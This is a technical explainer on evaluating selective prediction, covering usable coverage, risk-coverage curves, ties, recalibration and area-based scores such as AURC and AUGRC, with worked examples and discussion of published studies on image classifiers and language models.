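*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses a measure that makes the cause easy to see. For a tolerance t, each accepted question adds −t to a total if the model gets it right and 1 − t if it gets it wrong. The selective error is within the tolerance exactly when the total is zero or less. At a tolerance of 15%, each success subtracts 0.15 and each failure adds 0.85, so six successes are needed to offset one failure. Pair 1's total is −0.45 after three questions, rises to +0.40 after the mistake on question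 4, and falls to −0.05 after question 7. Offsetting one failure takes 19 successes at a tolerance of 5% and 99 at 1%.

At a tolerance of 15%, the loosest cut-off that qualifies gives Pair 1 a usable coverage of 80%, with a selective error of 12.5%. If the tester instead goes down the list and stops when the selective error first exceeds 15%, Pair 1 gets only 30%. Pair 2 gets 50% under both rules, so it ranks behind Pair 1 under the first and ahead of it under the second.

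Lin and Dong argue that a cut-off should qualify only if every tighter cut-off does too, since an isolated qualifying cut-off may be an accident of the data. But under this stricter rule, a single wrong answer at the top of the ranking makes usable coverage 0 at any tolerance below 100%, even if the next 999 answers are all right.

Taking the loosest cut-off fits the definition of usable coverage and is the better choice for a score, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee about new questions. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calls this rule "naive" when the user applies it to the raw error rate. Reporting the first-breach figure as well takes no extra work, and a big gap between the two, like Pair 1's, shows that the score depends on a few badly ranked questions.

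The software can also determine which cut-off is chosen without the tester noticing. Geifman and El-Yaniv find their cut-off by binary search on a cautious upper estimate of the error. The search checks the middle of the ranked list and then looks only in the half that seems promising. If the tester runs the same search on Pair 1's raw error at a tolerance of 15%, it starts at five accepted questions, finds an error of 20%, and moves to tighter cut-offs. It ends at 30% coverage and never reaches the 80% point. Checking every row avoids this and takes almost no time.

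On a large test set, if error rises as coverage falls, the problem is usually in the success predictor. Cattelan and Silva plot the curve of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an ImageNet classifier whose error never drops below 5% and rises at low coverage because its most confident answers include too many mistakes. When they replace its confidence score with a better one calculated from the same network outputs, without retraining, the model reaches 2% error at 55.3% coverage, compared with 36.2% coverage for another classifier, ViT-B/32-SAM. Galil and colleagues had used these two models to show that the more accurate one, EfficientNet-V2-XL, can be the worse choice under a strict error limit, and the new score reverses that result.

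### When the model already meets the target

If the model's error rate on the whole test is within the tolerance, usable coverage is 100% with any predictor. At a tolerance of 30%, Pair 1 gets full coverage, and would even if its predictor output 0.5 for every question. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured 92.0% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B on MATH, so at a tolerance of 10% its usable coverage would be 100% with any predictor.

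When the error tolerance is at or above the model's error rate, the user can accept every answer, so usable coverage is 100% whatever the predictor. This score is correct for the pair, but it doesn't help compare predictors. Finding a good predictor requires a tolerance below the model's error rate. As models improve, a tolerance that once separated the pairs may stop doing so.

### Ties and small accepted sets

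Suppose Pair 1's predictor had given 0.90 to each of its top four questions, three of which the model gets right. Any cut-off accepts all four or none, so the lowest coverage above zero is 40%, with an error of 25%. Usable coverage at a 10% error tolerance falls from 30% to 0. If the tester's software lists the three successes first and treats every question as a separate step, it still reports 30%. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, whose scores take only three values, warns that sorting tied questions by correctness artificially improves the result.

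Tied confidence scores are common. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) notes that scores are often exactly 0 or 1. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) examines a yes-or-no signal that puts 221 of 300 pieces of model reasoning in the trusted group, so a user of that signal can choose only 73.7% or 100% coverage.

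One remedy is to average over all the orders in which the tied questions could appear. Suppose the user has already accepted m questions with F failures, and the next g questions are tied and include b failures. After accepting j of the tied questions at random, the expected selective error is:

(F + j · b/g) / (m + j)

*ShiftGuard* and *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* both use this formula for the area under the curve, which keeps file order from affecting the result. In the tied version of Pair 1, the formula gives 25% whether one, two, three or four questions are accepted, so nothing qualifies at a tolerance of 10%, which is correct.

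Averaging the usable coverage itself over random orderings of the four tied questions would be a mistake. The one failure is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so usable coverage would be 0, 10%, 20% or 30%, with a mean of 15%. No cut-off gives the user any of these values except 0.

For usable coverage, the simplest treatment of ties is to keep only the points where p changes, as in step 4 of the procedure. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the same for areas and criticise earlier software for adding a point for every question, but their printed code doesn't quite do this. It compares each removed question with the one removed just before it, instead of the next one still accepted, so it records a point after removing the first question of a tied group. On the tied version of Pair 1, it would still produce a point at 30% coverage, with an error of 0% or 33% depending on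 which question came first.

Usable coverage is also unreliable when the accepted set is very small. Pair 1's 30% coverage at a tolerance of 10% rests on three right answers, and a model that gets one question in four wrong will get three in a row right 42% of the time. The left end of a risk-coverage curve is always noisy, however large the test, because its first few points are averages over a handful of questions. At a tolerance of 5%, one mistake among the first 19 accepted questions puts the error rate over the limit. Usable coverage of 2% on a 500-question test rests on ten answers, so the number of accepted questions belongs in the report next to the percentage.

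### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts a predictor's probabilities to match observed success rates. If it keeps the questions in the same order, the points on the curve stay the same, and so do usable coverage at every tolerance and error at any fixed coverage.

Squaring both predictors' probabilities does change accuracy at a fixed cut-off. 0.85 becomes 0.72 and 0.90 becomes 0.81, so with the cut-off still at 0.8, the user now accepts three questions from each pair, all answered correctly. Pair 2 loses its lead of 100% against 80%, although the models and the rankings haven't changed.

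Some common adjustments don't keep the order:

- Staircase methods such as isotonic regression give a whole group of questions the same new value, which creates ties and removes some of the possible cut-offs.
- Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With more than two classes, this can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. Cattelan and Silva can therefore tune the constant to improve the curve.
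- Separate adjustments for separate groups of questions keep the order within each group but can change it between them. In the Pap smear study, the researchers scaled each of five test portions differently, and they warn that the curve for the merged portions can differ appreciably from the average of the five.

A predictor that is badly calibrated on only part of the test does harm usable coverage. Kamath and colleagues found that their model was more overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones, so wrong answers to unfamiliar questions ranked above right answers to familiar ones.

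### What "0.8 PVR" means

The number attached to usable coverage is easy to misread because some sources state a minimum accuracy and others an error rate. PredictaBoard calls usable coverage the Predictably Valid Region (PVR), and on its website the 0.8 in "0.8 PVR" is the minimum accuracy on accepted questions, which allows 20% error. Galil and colleagues call the same measure SAC and also state a minimum accuracy, so their "SAC of 99%" allows 1% error. Lin and Dong state a target error rate, so their 0.15 allows 15% error.

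In the ten-question example, the 0.8 PVR is 80% for Pair 1 and 60% for Pair 2. Reading the 0.8 as a cut-off on p would wrongly give 50% for both pairs, and reading it as an 80% tolerance would wrongly give 100% for both.

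## Working out when a less accurate model gives more usable coverage

In the ten-question example, the pair with the weaker model had more usable coverage at strict error tolerances and less at loose ones. With real models and predictors, which pair has more usable coverage depends on each model's accuracy, how well each predictor separates successes from failures, and the error tolerance. Bayes' rule combines these factors in one inequality.

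### The break-even condition

Write A for the model's accuracy and e for the error tolerance. At a given cut-off, the user accepts a share s of the model's successes and a share f of its failures. As shares of the whole test, the accepted successes are A·s and the accepted failures are (1 − A)·f, so:

selective error = (1 − A)·f / [A·s + (1 − A)·f]

The pair meets the tolerance if this is at most e. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

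s / f ≥ [(1 − e)/e] × [(1 − A)/A]

A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 of getting a random question right. A 5% error tolerance requires odds of at least 19 to 1 on the accepted questions. The predictor must therefore raise the odds by a factor of at least 19/4 = 4.75, which means the user must accept a share of the successes at least 4.75 times the share of the failures they accept. The table gives the required ratio for other cases.

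| Model's accuracy | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 5% | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.2 | 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| 0.80 | 24.75 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 53.3 | 10.2 | 4.85 | 2.15 |
| 0.50 | 99 | 19 | 9 | 4 |

A required ratio of 1 or less means that the user can accept every question, since accepting everything gives s = f = 1.

The tolerance changes every model's required ratio by the same factor, so a model with 65% accuracy needs a ratio 2.15 times as high as a model with 80% accuracy at every tolerance. When the two pairs have the same coverage and the same selective error, that factor has two parts. The weaker model has fewer successes, so the user must accept a share of them that is 0.80/0.65 = 1.23 times as large. It also has more failures, so the user can accept a share of them only 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 times as large.

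If two predictors separate successes from failures equally well, the more accurate model therefore has at least as much usable coverage. The less accurate model can have more only if its predictor separates them better.

### The ceiling

Even a perfect predictor can't make a weak model cover everything. The accepted questions must contain at least a share 1 − e of right answers, and the right answers can't make up more than a share A of the test. So (1 − e) × coverage ≤ A, and:

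usable coverage ≤ min(1, A / (1 − e))

A predictor reaches this ceiling by ranking every success above every failure. The user then accepts all the successes and adds failures until the error rate among accepted answers reaches the tolerance e. Kamath and colleagues' results for question answering fit the formula. At both of their tolerances, the coverage of a perfect ordering multiplied by 1 − e is 59.9%, which must be their model's accuracy.

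The coverage ceiling can rule out the weaker model before anyone trains a predictor for it. If the stronger model and its predictor already cover 80% of the questions at a 5% error tolerance, a model with 70% accuracy can't match that coverage, because it can cover at most 0.70/0.95, or 74%.

A pair can fall just short of the ceiling even when its predictor makes no ranking mistakes. At a 5% tolerance, Galil and colleagues' stock forecaster with 40% accuracy has a ceiling of 0.4/0.95 = 42%, but its usable coverage is 40% because all its failures have the same confidence, so the user can't accept just a few of them. Their other forecaster gives every prediction the same confidence, so its ratio is always 1 and its coverage jumps from 0 to 1 at a tolerance of 5%.

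### A worked example with bell curves

To turn these inequalities into coverage figures, we need to assume how the predictor's scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that the scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, with a higher mean for successes. If we scale the scores so that the standard deviation is 1 and the failures have mean 0, and the successes then have mean d, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

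The two pairs of model and predictor in this example are invented. The stronger model has an accuracy of 0.80, and its predictor has an AUROC of 0.70, so d = 0.74. The weaker model has an accuracy of 0.65, and its predictor has an AUROC of 0.90, so d = 1.81.

| Error tolerance | Stronger model: ceiling | Stronger model: usable coverage | Weaker model: ceiling | Weaker model: usable coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
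| 1% | 81% | under 0.01% | 66% | 12% |
| 5% | 84% | 8% | 68% | 41% |
| 10% | 89% | 42% | 72% | 58% |
| 13% | 92% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 77% |

The calculation for the 10% row goes as follows.

1. The stronger model needs s/f of at least (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) = 2.25.
2. At a cut-off c on the score, s = Φ(d − c) and f = Φ(−c). The ratio s/f rises with c, so a spreadsheet can find the lowest c at which it reaches 2.25. This is c = 0.80, where s = 0.477 and f = 0.212.
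3. Coverage is 0.80 × 0.477 + 0.20 × 0.212 = 0.424.
4. The weaker model needs a ratio of 9 × (0.35/0.65) = 4.85. Its predictor reaches this at c = 0.975, where s = 0.799 and f = 0.165.
5. Its coverage is 0.65 × 0.799 + 0.35 × 0.165 = 0.577.

At this tolerance, a user accepts 80% of the weaker model's correct answers but fewer than half of the stronger model's. The two models have equal usable coverage, about 65%, at a tolerance just below 13%. At higher tolerances the stronger model has more usable coverage, and from 20% upward its predictor no longer matters.

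### How much better the predictor has to be

The same calculation runs backwards. If a pair has coverage C at a selective error of exactly e, the accepted successes make up C(1 − e) of the test and the accepted failures Ce. So:

s = C(1 − e)/A and f = Ce/(1 − A)

We can use the bell curves to compute d from s and f, and then the AUROC from d. The next table keeps the stronger pair unchanged and shows the AUROC the 65%-accurate model's predictor needs to match that pair.

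| Error tolerance | Coverage to match | AUROC the weaker model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 13% | 65% | 0.90 |
| 14% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 15% | 78% | impossible (ceiling 76%) |

A moderately better predictor makes up for 15 points of accuracy at a strict tolerance, but no predictor can at a loose one. At a 5% tolerance, the stronger model would match the weaker one's 41% coverage if its own predictor improved from 0.70 to about 0.81, which is still well below the weaker model's 0.90. Someone whose stronger model gives less coverage at a strict tolerance should therefore look at its predictor before switching models.

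### The same AUROC can give very different coverage

These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while usable coverage at a strict tolerance depends mostly on the top of it. Suppose the weaker model's predictor ranks a tenth of the failures above every success and the rest below every success. Its AUROC is again 0.90. The misplaced failures make up 3.5% of the test and the successes 65%. The lowest selective error comes from accepting exactly these two groups, and it is 3.5/68.5, or 5.1%. Usable coverage at a 5% tolerance is therefore 0, compared with 41% under the bell-curve assumption. At a 10% tolerance it is 72%, the ceiling, compared with 58%.

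The bell curves can also overstate s/f at high cut-offs. They imply that s/f grows without limit as the cut-off rises, so every pair meets every tolerance at some tiny coverage. With a real predictor, s/f can level off, because the language model may get some questions wrong for a reason the predictor doesn't detect, such as a common misconception. Those failures score near the top, so raising the cut-off doesn't remove them. Published AUROC and accuracy figures are enough for a rough guess at whether a reversal is possible, but only the measured accuracy-rejection curves can confirm one.

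### Reversals among image classifiers

Galil and colleagues ran the largest search for this effect, testing 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. They used each classifier's softmax response as its success predictor. With this predictor and a 5% tolerance, EfficientNet-V2-XL has no usable coverage, while the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% selective accuracy at every coverage below 50%.

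EfficientNet-V2-XL also had the lowest AUROC of the models in the study. Its ratio s/f never reaches the value that the condition above requires for its accuracy, even among its most confident answers. The problem was the predictor, since Cattelan and Silva's better confidence score removed the reversal without any retraining.

The best of the 523 classifiers, a vision transformer, had 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. The ceiling formula shows that 95% accuracy on 80% of the images requires an overall accuracy of at least 76%, so a model can have both high accuracy and predictable failures.

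Larger, more accurate models don't reliably have more predictable failures, as measured by AUROC. In the DLA family of architectures, larger and more accurate models had a higher AUROC, but in the XCiT family, AUROC got worse as the models got larger. Galil and colleagues also compared models with the same architecture that differed in only one training method. Knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to copy the outputs of another model (the teacher), improved AUROC more than any other method they tried, often even when the teacher had a poor AUROC. A developer can therefore change how predictable a model's failures are without changing its architecture.

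These are image classifiers from 2022 and earlier, which assign a probability to each label in a fixed list. Language models produce free text, so their confidence has to be estimated another way.

### The evidence from language models

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained the same open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways and compared the results. In each case the model writes its answer and then states a confidence between 0 and 1, which serves as the success predictor. This predictor sees the finished answer, so PredictaBoard's rules would bar it. The three trainings differ in what they reward:

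- RLVR rewards right answers and ignores the stated confidence.
- RLCR adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, as in the Brier score.
- RLSR ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence. A right answer earns a reward that grows with its rank, and a wrong answer costs the same amount.

After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, all three versions scored between 57% and 59% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% accuracy, which is an error tolerance of 25%. They chose each cut-off on 1,272 validation questions and applied it to 1,273 test questions.

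| Training | Coverage, validation | Accuracy, validation | Coverage, test | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | target never met | 66.6% at the highest cut-off | – | – |
| RLCR | 1.7% | 81.0% | 1.4% | 72.2% |
| RLSR | 3.0% | 78.9% | 3.0% | 78.9% |

This example shows the other half of the argument, that models of nearly equal accuracy can have different usable coverage. The accuracies are too close for it to be a case of a weaker model overtaking a stronger one. By the break-even condition, at 58% accuracy and a tolerance of 25%, the user needs to accept successes at only 2.2 times the rate of failures, but RLVR's most confident answers reach a ratio of about 1.4.

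The gap between RLCR and RLSR is less certain than it looks in the table. The test percentages correspond to 13 right answers out of 18 for RLCR and 30 out of 38 for RLSR. One more right answer would have put RLCR above the target. Both coverages are also far below the ceiling, which is between 76% and 79% here.

Other results in the paper support the claim that RLSR improves the predictor. On questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong, differences in accuracy can't explain differences in confidence. RLVR's average confidence was 1.00 on the right answers and 0.98 on the wrong ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.39 for RLCR, and 0.89 and 0.52 for RLSR.

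The paper comes closest to reporting a reversal in a remark about its curves. When the models answer everything, RLSR's error rate is typically about the same as the others' or slightly higher, but it drops faster as coverage falls. So in some of these tests the slightly less accurate model probably gives more usable coverage at strict error tolerances, though the difference in accuracy is small.

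Changing the predictor had a bigger effect than that. Luo and colleagues also scored RLVR's answers by self-consistency, the share of eight responses to a question that agree on the answer. On the two question-answering sets closest to the training data, RLVR's accuracy on the most confident tenth of the questions rose from 45.5% with stated confidence to 78.5% with self-consistency. RLCR, which they retrained for each predictor, went from 53.5% to 69.5%. RLCR is ahead with stated confidence and RLVR with self-consistency, so which model has more predictable failures depends on the predictor. Self-consistency also needs eight answers for every question.

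*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tested two sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model on multiple-choice questions. The predictor was the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer (a token is a word or part of one). The paper compared each pair of model and predictor with its ceiling, this time at a fixed coverage. If coverage is at most the model's overall accuracy A, a perfect predictor gives 100% accuracy on the accepted questions, and above that it gives A/coverage. The selective-classification gap is this ceiling minus the pair's actual selective accuracy.

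In the invented example, at 80% coverage, the stronger pair has a selective accuracy of about 85% against a ceiling of 100%, a gap of 15 points. The weaker pair has about 78% against a ceiling of 81%, a gap of 3 points. The stronger pair is still the better choice at that coverage. A small gap means that the predictor achieves most of the selective accuracy its model allows, but it doesn't show how high that ceiling is.

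For Gemma, the larger model was more accurate and had a smaller gap, averaged over all levels of coverage. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the smaller gap to greater capacity, but accuracy alone changes the gap. If a predictor ranks the questions at random, selective accuracy equals the model's accuracy, A, at every coverage, and the average gap is A × ln(1/A), where ln is the natural logarithm. The last two columns below apply that formula to Rabanser and Papernot's figures.

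| Model and test | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap with a random ranking | Measured gap as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 11.4 points | 32.4 points | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 9.1 points | 25.7 points | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 10.7 points | 30.8 points | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 8.2 points | 21.9 points | 37% |

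By this measure, the larger model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the smaller model's does. Its smaller gap comes from its higher accuracy. When two predictors separate about equally well, the break-even condition favours the more accurate model, so the smaller model is unlikely to give more usable coverage here at any tolerance. A single average can't rule that out at the very top of the ranking, though.

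Average AUROCs can also make a reversal appear where there is none. For a 5% tolerance, putting GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on MATH and the average AUROC of Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes into the bell-curve calculation gives a usable coverage of 55% at low reasoning and 47% at high, so the less accurate setting appears better. With the AUROCs for MATH alone, the same calculation gives 73% at low and 92% at high, so there is no reversal.

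Neither Luo and colleagues nor Rabanser and Papernot set out to find a language model with more usable coverage than one several points more accurate, and neither show a clear case. PredictaBoard's opening illustration does show one, in which a system with 50% accuracy has more usable coverage than a system with 66%. The less accurate system there needs a ratio s/f almost twice as high as the other's.

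### Why real pairs fall short of the ceiling

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources.

- Bayes noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the input, for example because the correct label is ambiguous.
- Approximation error arises when the model is too simple to learn the rule that the data would support. On two image datasets, a small network had a larger gap than two bigger ones.
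- Ranking error is the loss from accepting the wrong questions. They define it as the average chance of success on the questions that an ideal ranking would accept, minus the average chance on the questions that the actual ranking accepts.
- Statistical noise comes from the finite test. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions.
- The last source collects practical faults, mainly incomplete training and test data that differ from the training data. For a cancer-detection classifier, the gap grew when the images came from a different hospital.

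For a predictor that sees only the question, a model's run-to-run randomness has the same effect as Bayes noise. In the invented test of repeated runs, the model is right on 70% of single runs, so its usable coverage at a 5% tolerance could be at most 74%. But usable coverage is 0 even with a predictor that knows the model's exact chance of being right on each question. That predictor already has zero ranking error, so improving it would not help unless it could see the model's answer.

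Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of noise by splitting MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to how well people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller Gemma model, the average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 points on the noisiest. A random ranking gives an average gap of at most 36.8 points at any accuracy, so the model's confidence did little better than chance, if at all, on the noisiest quarter, where errors are most likely.

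The paper also treats the five sources as an error budget, with a theorem that the gap is at most their sum. As printed, the theorem fails in simple cases. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to every question when "yes" is right for a random 20% of them. At 20% coverage, the ceiling on accuracy is 100% and the classifier's accuracy is 20%, so the gap is 80 points. The Bayes noise is 20 points, and by the paper's definitions the approximation and ranking errors are both 0. The problem is the approximation term, which compares the classifier's chance of being right with the chance that the answer is "yes". If that term measured how far the classifier falls short of the best possible classifier on the accepted questions, it would be 60 points and the sum would equal the gap. The five sources are still a useful list of things to check, but the printed formulas shouldn't be used to divide a measured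 gap among them. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that the terms interact, since a larger model often improves both its answers and its confidence.

### Why recalibration that keeps the order can't help

Recalibration that keeps the questions in the same order doesn't change the accuracy-rejection curve. It doesn't change the model's accuracy either, so the ceiling and the gap stay the same.

In Luo and colleagues' medical test, for example, RLVR's stated confidence was far too high, so they applied temperature scaling, which in their set-up adjusts a single number and always keeps the order of the scores. The best temperature was about 48, which compressed the range from 0–1 to 0.38–0.62. Because the order stayed the same, the scores were better calibrated but no more useful for choosing which questions to answer, and the most confident answers were still right only 66.6% of the time.

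With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one input has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. At a temperature of 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks first. They argue that such swaps are rare, and in their experiments temperature scaling left the gap largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues, however, found that temperature scaling consistently and greatly improved AUROC and selective performance across their ImageNet classifiers.

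Part of the argument that temperature scaling rarely reorders inputs is weak. Rabanser and Papernot correctly point out that two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but the two swap places whenever such a temperature lies between 1 and the chosen value, so many pairs could still swap. How many do has to be measured, and it may depend on the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet and at most 196 in Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments. For a success predictor that gives a single probability per question, temperature scaling can't change the order at all.

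The predictor can close the gap only if it has information that reorders the questions. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. Five fine-tuned copies of the smaller Gemma model also reduced it, but temperature scaling improved that model's calibration without changing its gap. A separately trained success predictor can also reorder questions, since it can detect signs of failure that the model's own confidence doesn't reflect.

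That gives a practical test for ranking error. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on an image classifier's internal features to predict its mistakes, and checked whether it beat the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, where that confidence was already a good guide, the network gained almost nothing during training. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it gained a lot for ordinary classifiers and very little for the averaged ones. Their plots show the change since the first round of training, not the advantage itself, so they are better evidence of which classifiers leave room for a better predictor than of how much room they leave. Anyone with a model's past results can run the same check. If a predictor trained on them ranks new questions better than the model's confidence does, some of the gap was ranking error, and the model may have more usable coverage than you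 would estimate from its first score.

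## Choosing between a fixed error tolerance, an area under the curve and a cost

An accuracy-rejection curve gives an error rate for every coverage, but ranking pairs of models and success predictors requires one number for each pair. The tester can read off the coverage at a fixed error tolerance, average the error rate over all coverages, or assign costs to errors and rejections and find the cut-off with the lowest cost. These methods pick different winners on the worked examples from earlier sections because each weights the parts of the curve differently.

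### What a fixed tolerance leaves out

Usable coverage suits a user whose error limit is set externally, such as by a contract that allows 5% errors. But the score depends on a single point. In the ten-question example, Pair 1 has a usable coverage of 30% at a tolerance of 12% and 80% at 13%, while Pair 2 has 50% at both. If the limit is only a rough guess, that guess can determine which pair scores higher. The same problem occurs with real data at a tolerance of zero. In the Pap smear study, one classifier reached 18.3% coverage before its first error and a combination of two classifiers reached 72.8%. One confidently misclassified image out of 917 is enough to produce the lower figure.

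Usable coverage also gives no credit for an error rate well below the limit. At a tolerance of 10%, a pair that covers half the questions with no mistakes scores the same as one that covers half and gets a tenth of those wrong.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept fixed limits for a particular application. They argue that people developing and comparing methods need a score that covers all cut-offs, as AUROC does for ordinary classifiers.

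### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The most common score of this kind is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. On a test of n questions, it is the average of the selective errors at every possible coverage. With F(k) for the number of failures among the k questions the predictor ranks highest:

AURC = (1/n) · Σ F(k)/k, for k from 1 to n

A lower AURC is better. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, equals 1 − AURC if the tester computes both as the same kind of average. Pair 1's ten selective errors sum to 1.41 and Pair 2's to 1.77, so their AURCs are 0.141 and 0.177, and their AUARCs are 0.86 and 0.82.

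Pair 1 therefore has the lower AURC, although Pair 2 has more usable coverage at every tolerance below 12.5%. About 91% of Pair 2's AURC comes from coverages of 70% and above, where its selective error is between 29% and 50%. A user with a 10% error limit would never accept answers to that many questions, but AURC still includes those coverages in its average.

Cattelan and Silva point out that when two curves cross, each pair is better for some users, but AURC doesn't show which users. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which a selection policy got a good area because it was best at 50–70% coverage, but did poorly at the fixed coverage of 80%.

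### Adjusting the area for accuracy

An AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect predictor on a weak model or from a useless predictor on a model with 95% accuracy. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed the excess AURC (E-AURC) to separate the two. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect ordering of the same answers would get. On a large test, for a model with accuracy A:

best possible AURC = 1 − A + A · ln A

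E-AURC = AURC − best possible AURC

In the ten-question example, the best ordering of Pair 1's answers has an AURC of 0.065, so Pair 1's E-AURC is 0.076. Pair 2's predictor ranks every success above every failure, so its E-AURC is 0.

Galil and colleagues found that E-AURC, the same quantity as the average gap Rabanser and Papernot measured, still depends heavily on accuracy. For a model with accuracy A, a random ranking has an AURC of 1 − A and a gap of A · ln(1/A). The gap is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and almost six times as large, 0.28, at 65% accuracy, though both rankings are equally uninformative.

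Cattelan and Silva's normalised version, NAURC, divides by the random predictor's value:

NAURC = (AURC − best possible AURC) / (1 − A − best possible AURC)

NAURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, whatever the model's accuracy. The Gemma models' measured gaps were 35% to 37% of the gap for a random ordering, so their NAURC is 0.35 to 0.37.

Cattelan and Silva measured a NAURC of 0.44 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, the image classifier with the faulty confidence score. Their replacement score lowered it to 0.17, close to the 0.18 of VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

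E-AURC and NAURC are attempts to grade the predictor by itself, and Pair 2 gets a perfect 0 on both. Like AUROC, they are the wrong scores for ranking pairs, but they help a developer find out whether the model or the predictor needs work. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) uses E-AURC to check how well Android malware detectors rank their own errors. At each labelling budget tested, the detector with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are right, did not have the lowest E-AURC.

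### A few confident failures can decide AURC

Traub and colleagues object to AURC itself. Once a failure enters the accepted set, it stays in the average at every larger coverage, and it counts for most when the set is small. A failure at position r in the ranking adds this much to AURC:

(1/n) · (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n)

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent for an unlimited supply of questions. AURC is the ordinary error rate with each failure multiplied by −ln(c), where c is the coverage at which the user first accepts that question. The multipliers average 1 over all questions, so AURC gives more weight to failures on high-confidence questions and less to the rest, while the total weight stays the same.

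The table gives the multipliers for a test of 1,000 questions. Its last column is for AUGRC, the measure that Traub and colleagues propose instead.

| Position of the failure in the ranking | Multiplier in AURC | Multiplier in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 100th | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 500th | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000th | 0.001 | 0.001 |

As a result, AURC can improve when both the model and the ordering get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with invented rankings of 20 predictions. Here is another example with 20 questions and two new pairs.

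| | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers | 1, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 12 to 17 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Usable coverage at 5% tolerance | 0 | 55% |
| Usable coverage at 10% tolerance | 80% | 60% |

Pair 3 has better accuracy and AUROC, but one mistake at the top of the list makes its AURC much worse.

Traub and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when they compared two pairs of classifier and confidence score. The first pair's score came from a network trained with an option to abstain. The second's measured the uncertainty of a network's predictions over repeated runs with parts of it randomly switched off. The first pair had better accuracy and AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. Four of the first pair's 446 mistakes, all among the 27% of images it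 was most confident about, caused the early peaks in its curve. For both pairs, the most confident mistakes were on photographs with ambiguous or wrong labels. AURC can therefore penalise a pair heavily for labelling errors.

### AUGRC

AURC averages the share of accepted questions that the model gets wrong. Traub and colleagues instead average the generalised risk, which is the share of *all* questions that the user accepts and the model gets wrong. This risk is 0 when no questions are accepted and never falls as coverage grows, so a single error among the first accepted questions can't produce a peak. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, and lower is better.

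If the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen question, AUGRC is the chance that a second random question is a failure and ranks above the first.

- The first question is a success and the second a failure with probability A(1 − A), and the failure then ranks higher with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both are failures with probability (1 − A)², and the second ranks higher half the time.

Adding the two cases:

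AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · A · (1 − A) + ½ · (1 − A)²

(Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that two random questions are either both failures or a failure ranked above a success. Taken literally, that probability is twice AUGRC, which can't exceed ½.)

The formula guarantees that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. Pair 3 has the better (lower) AUGRC in the 20-question example, 0.069 against 0.090. Pair 1 has the better AUGRC in the ten-question example, 0.085 against 0.125.

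Traub and colleagues then compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set, ranked the scores on each resample and averaged the ranks. The top three scores differed between AUGRC and AURC on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the abstention-trained score moved from eighth place to third.

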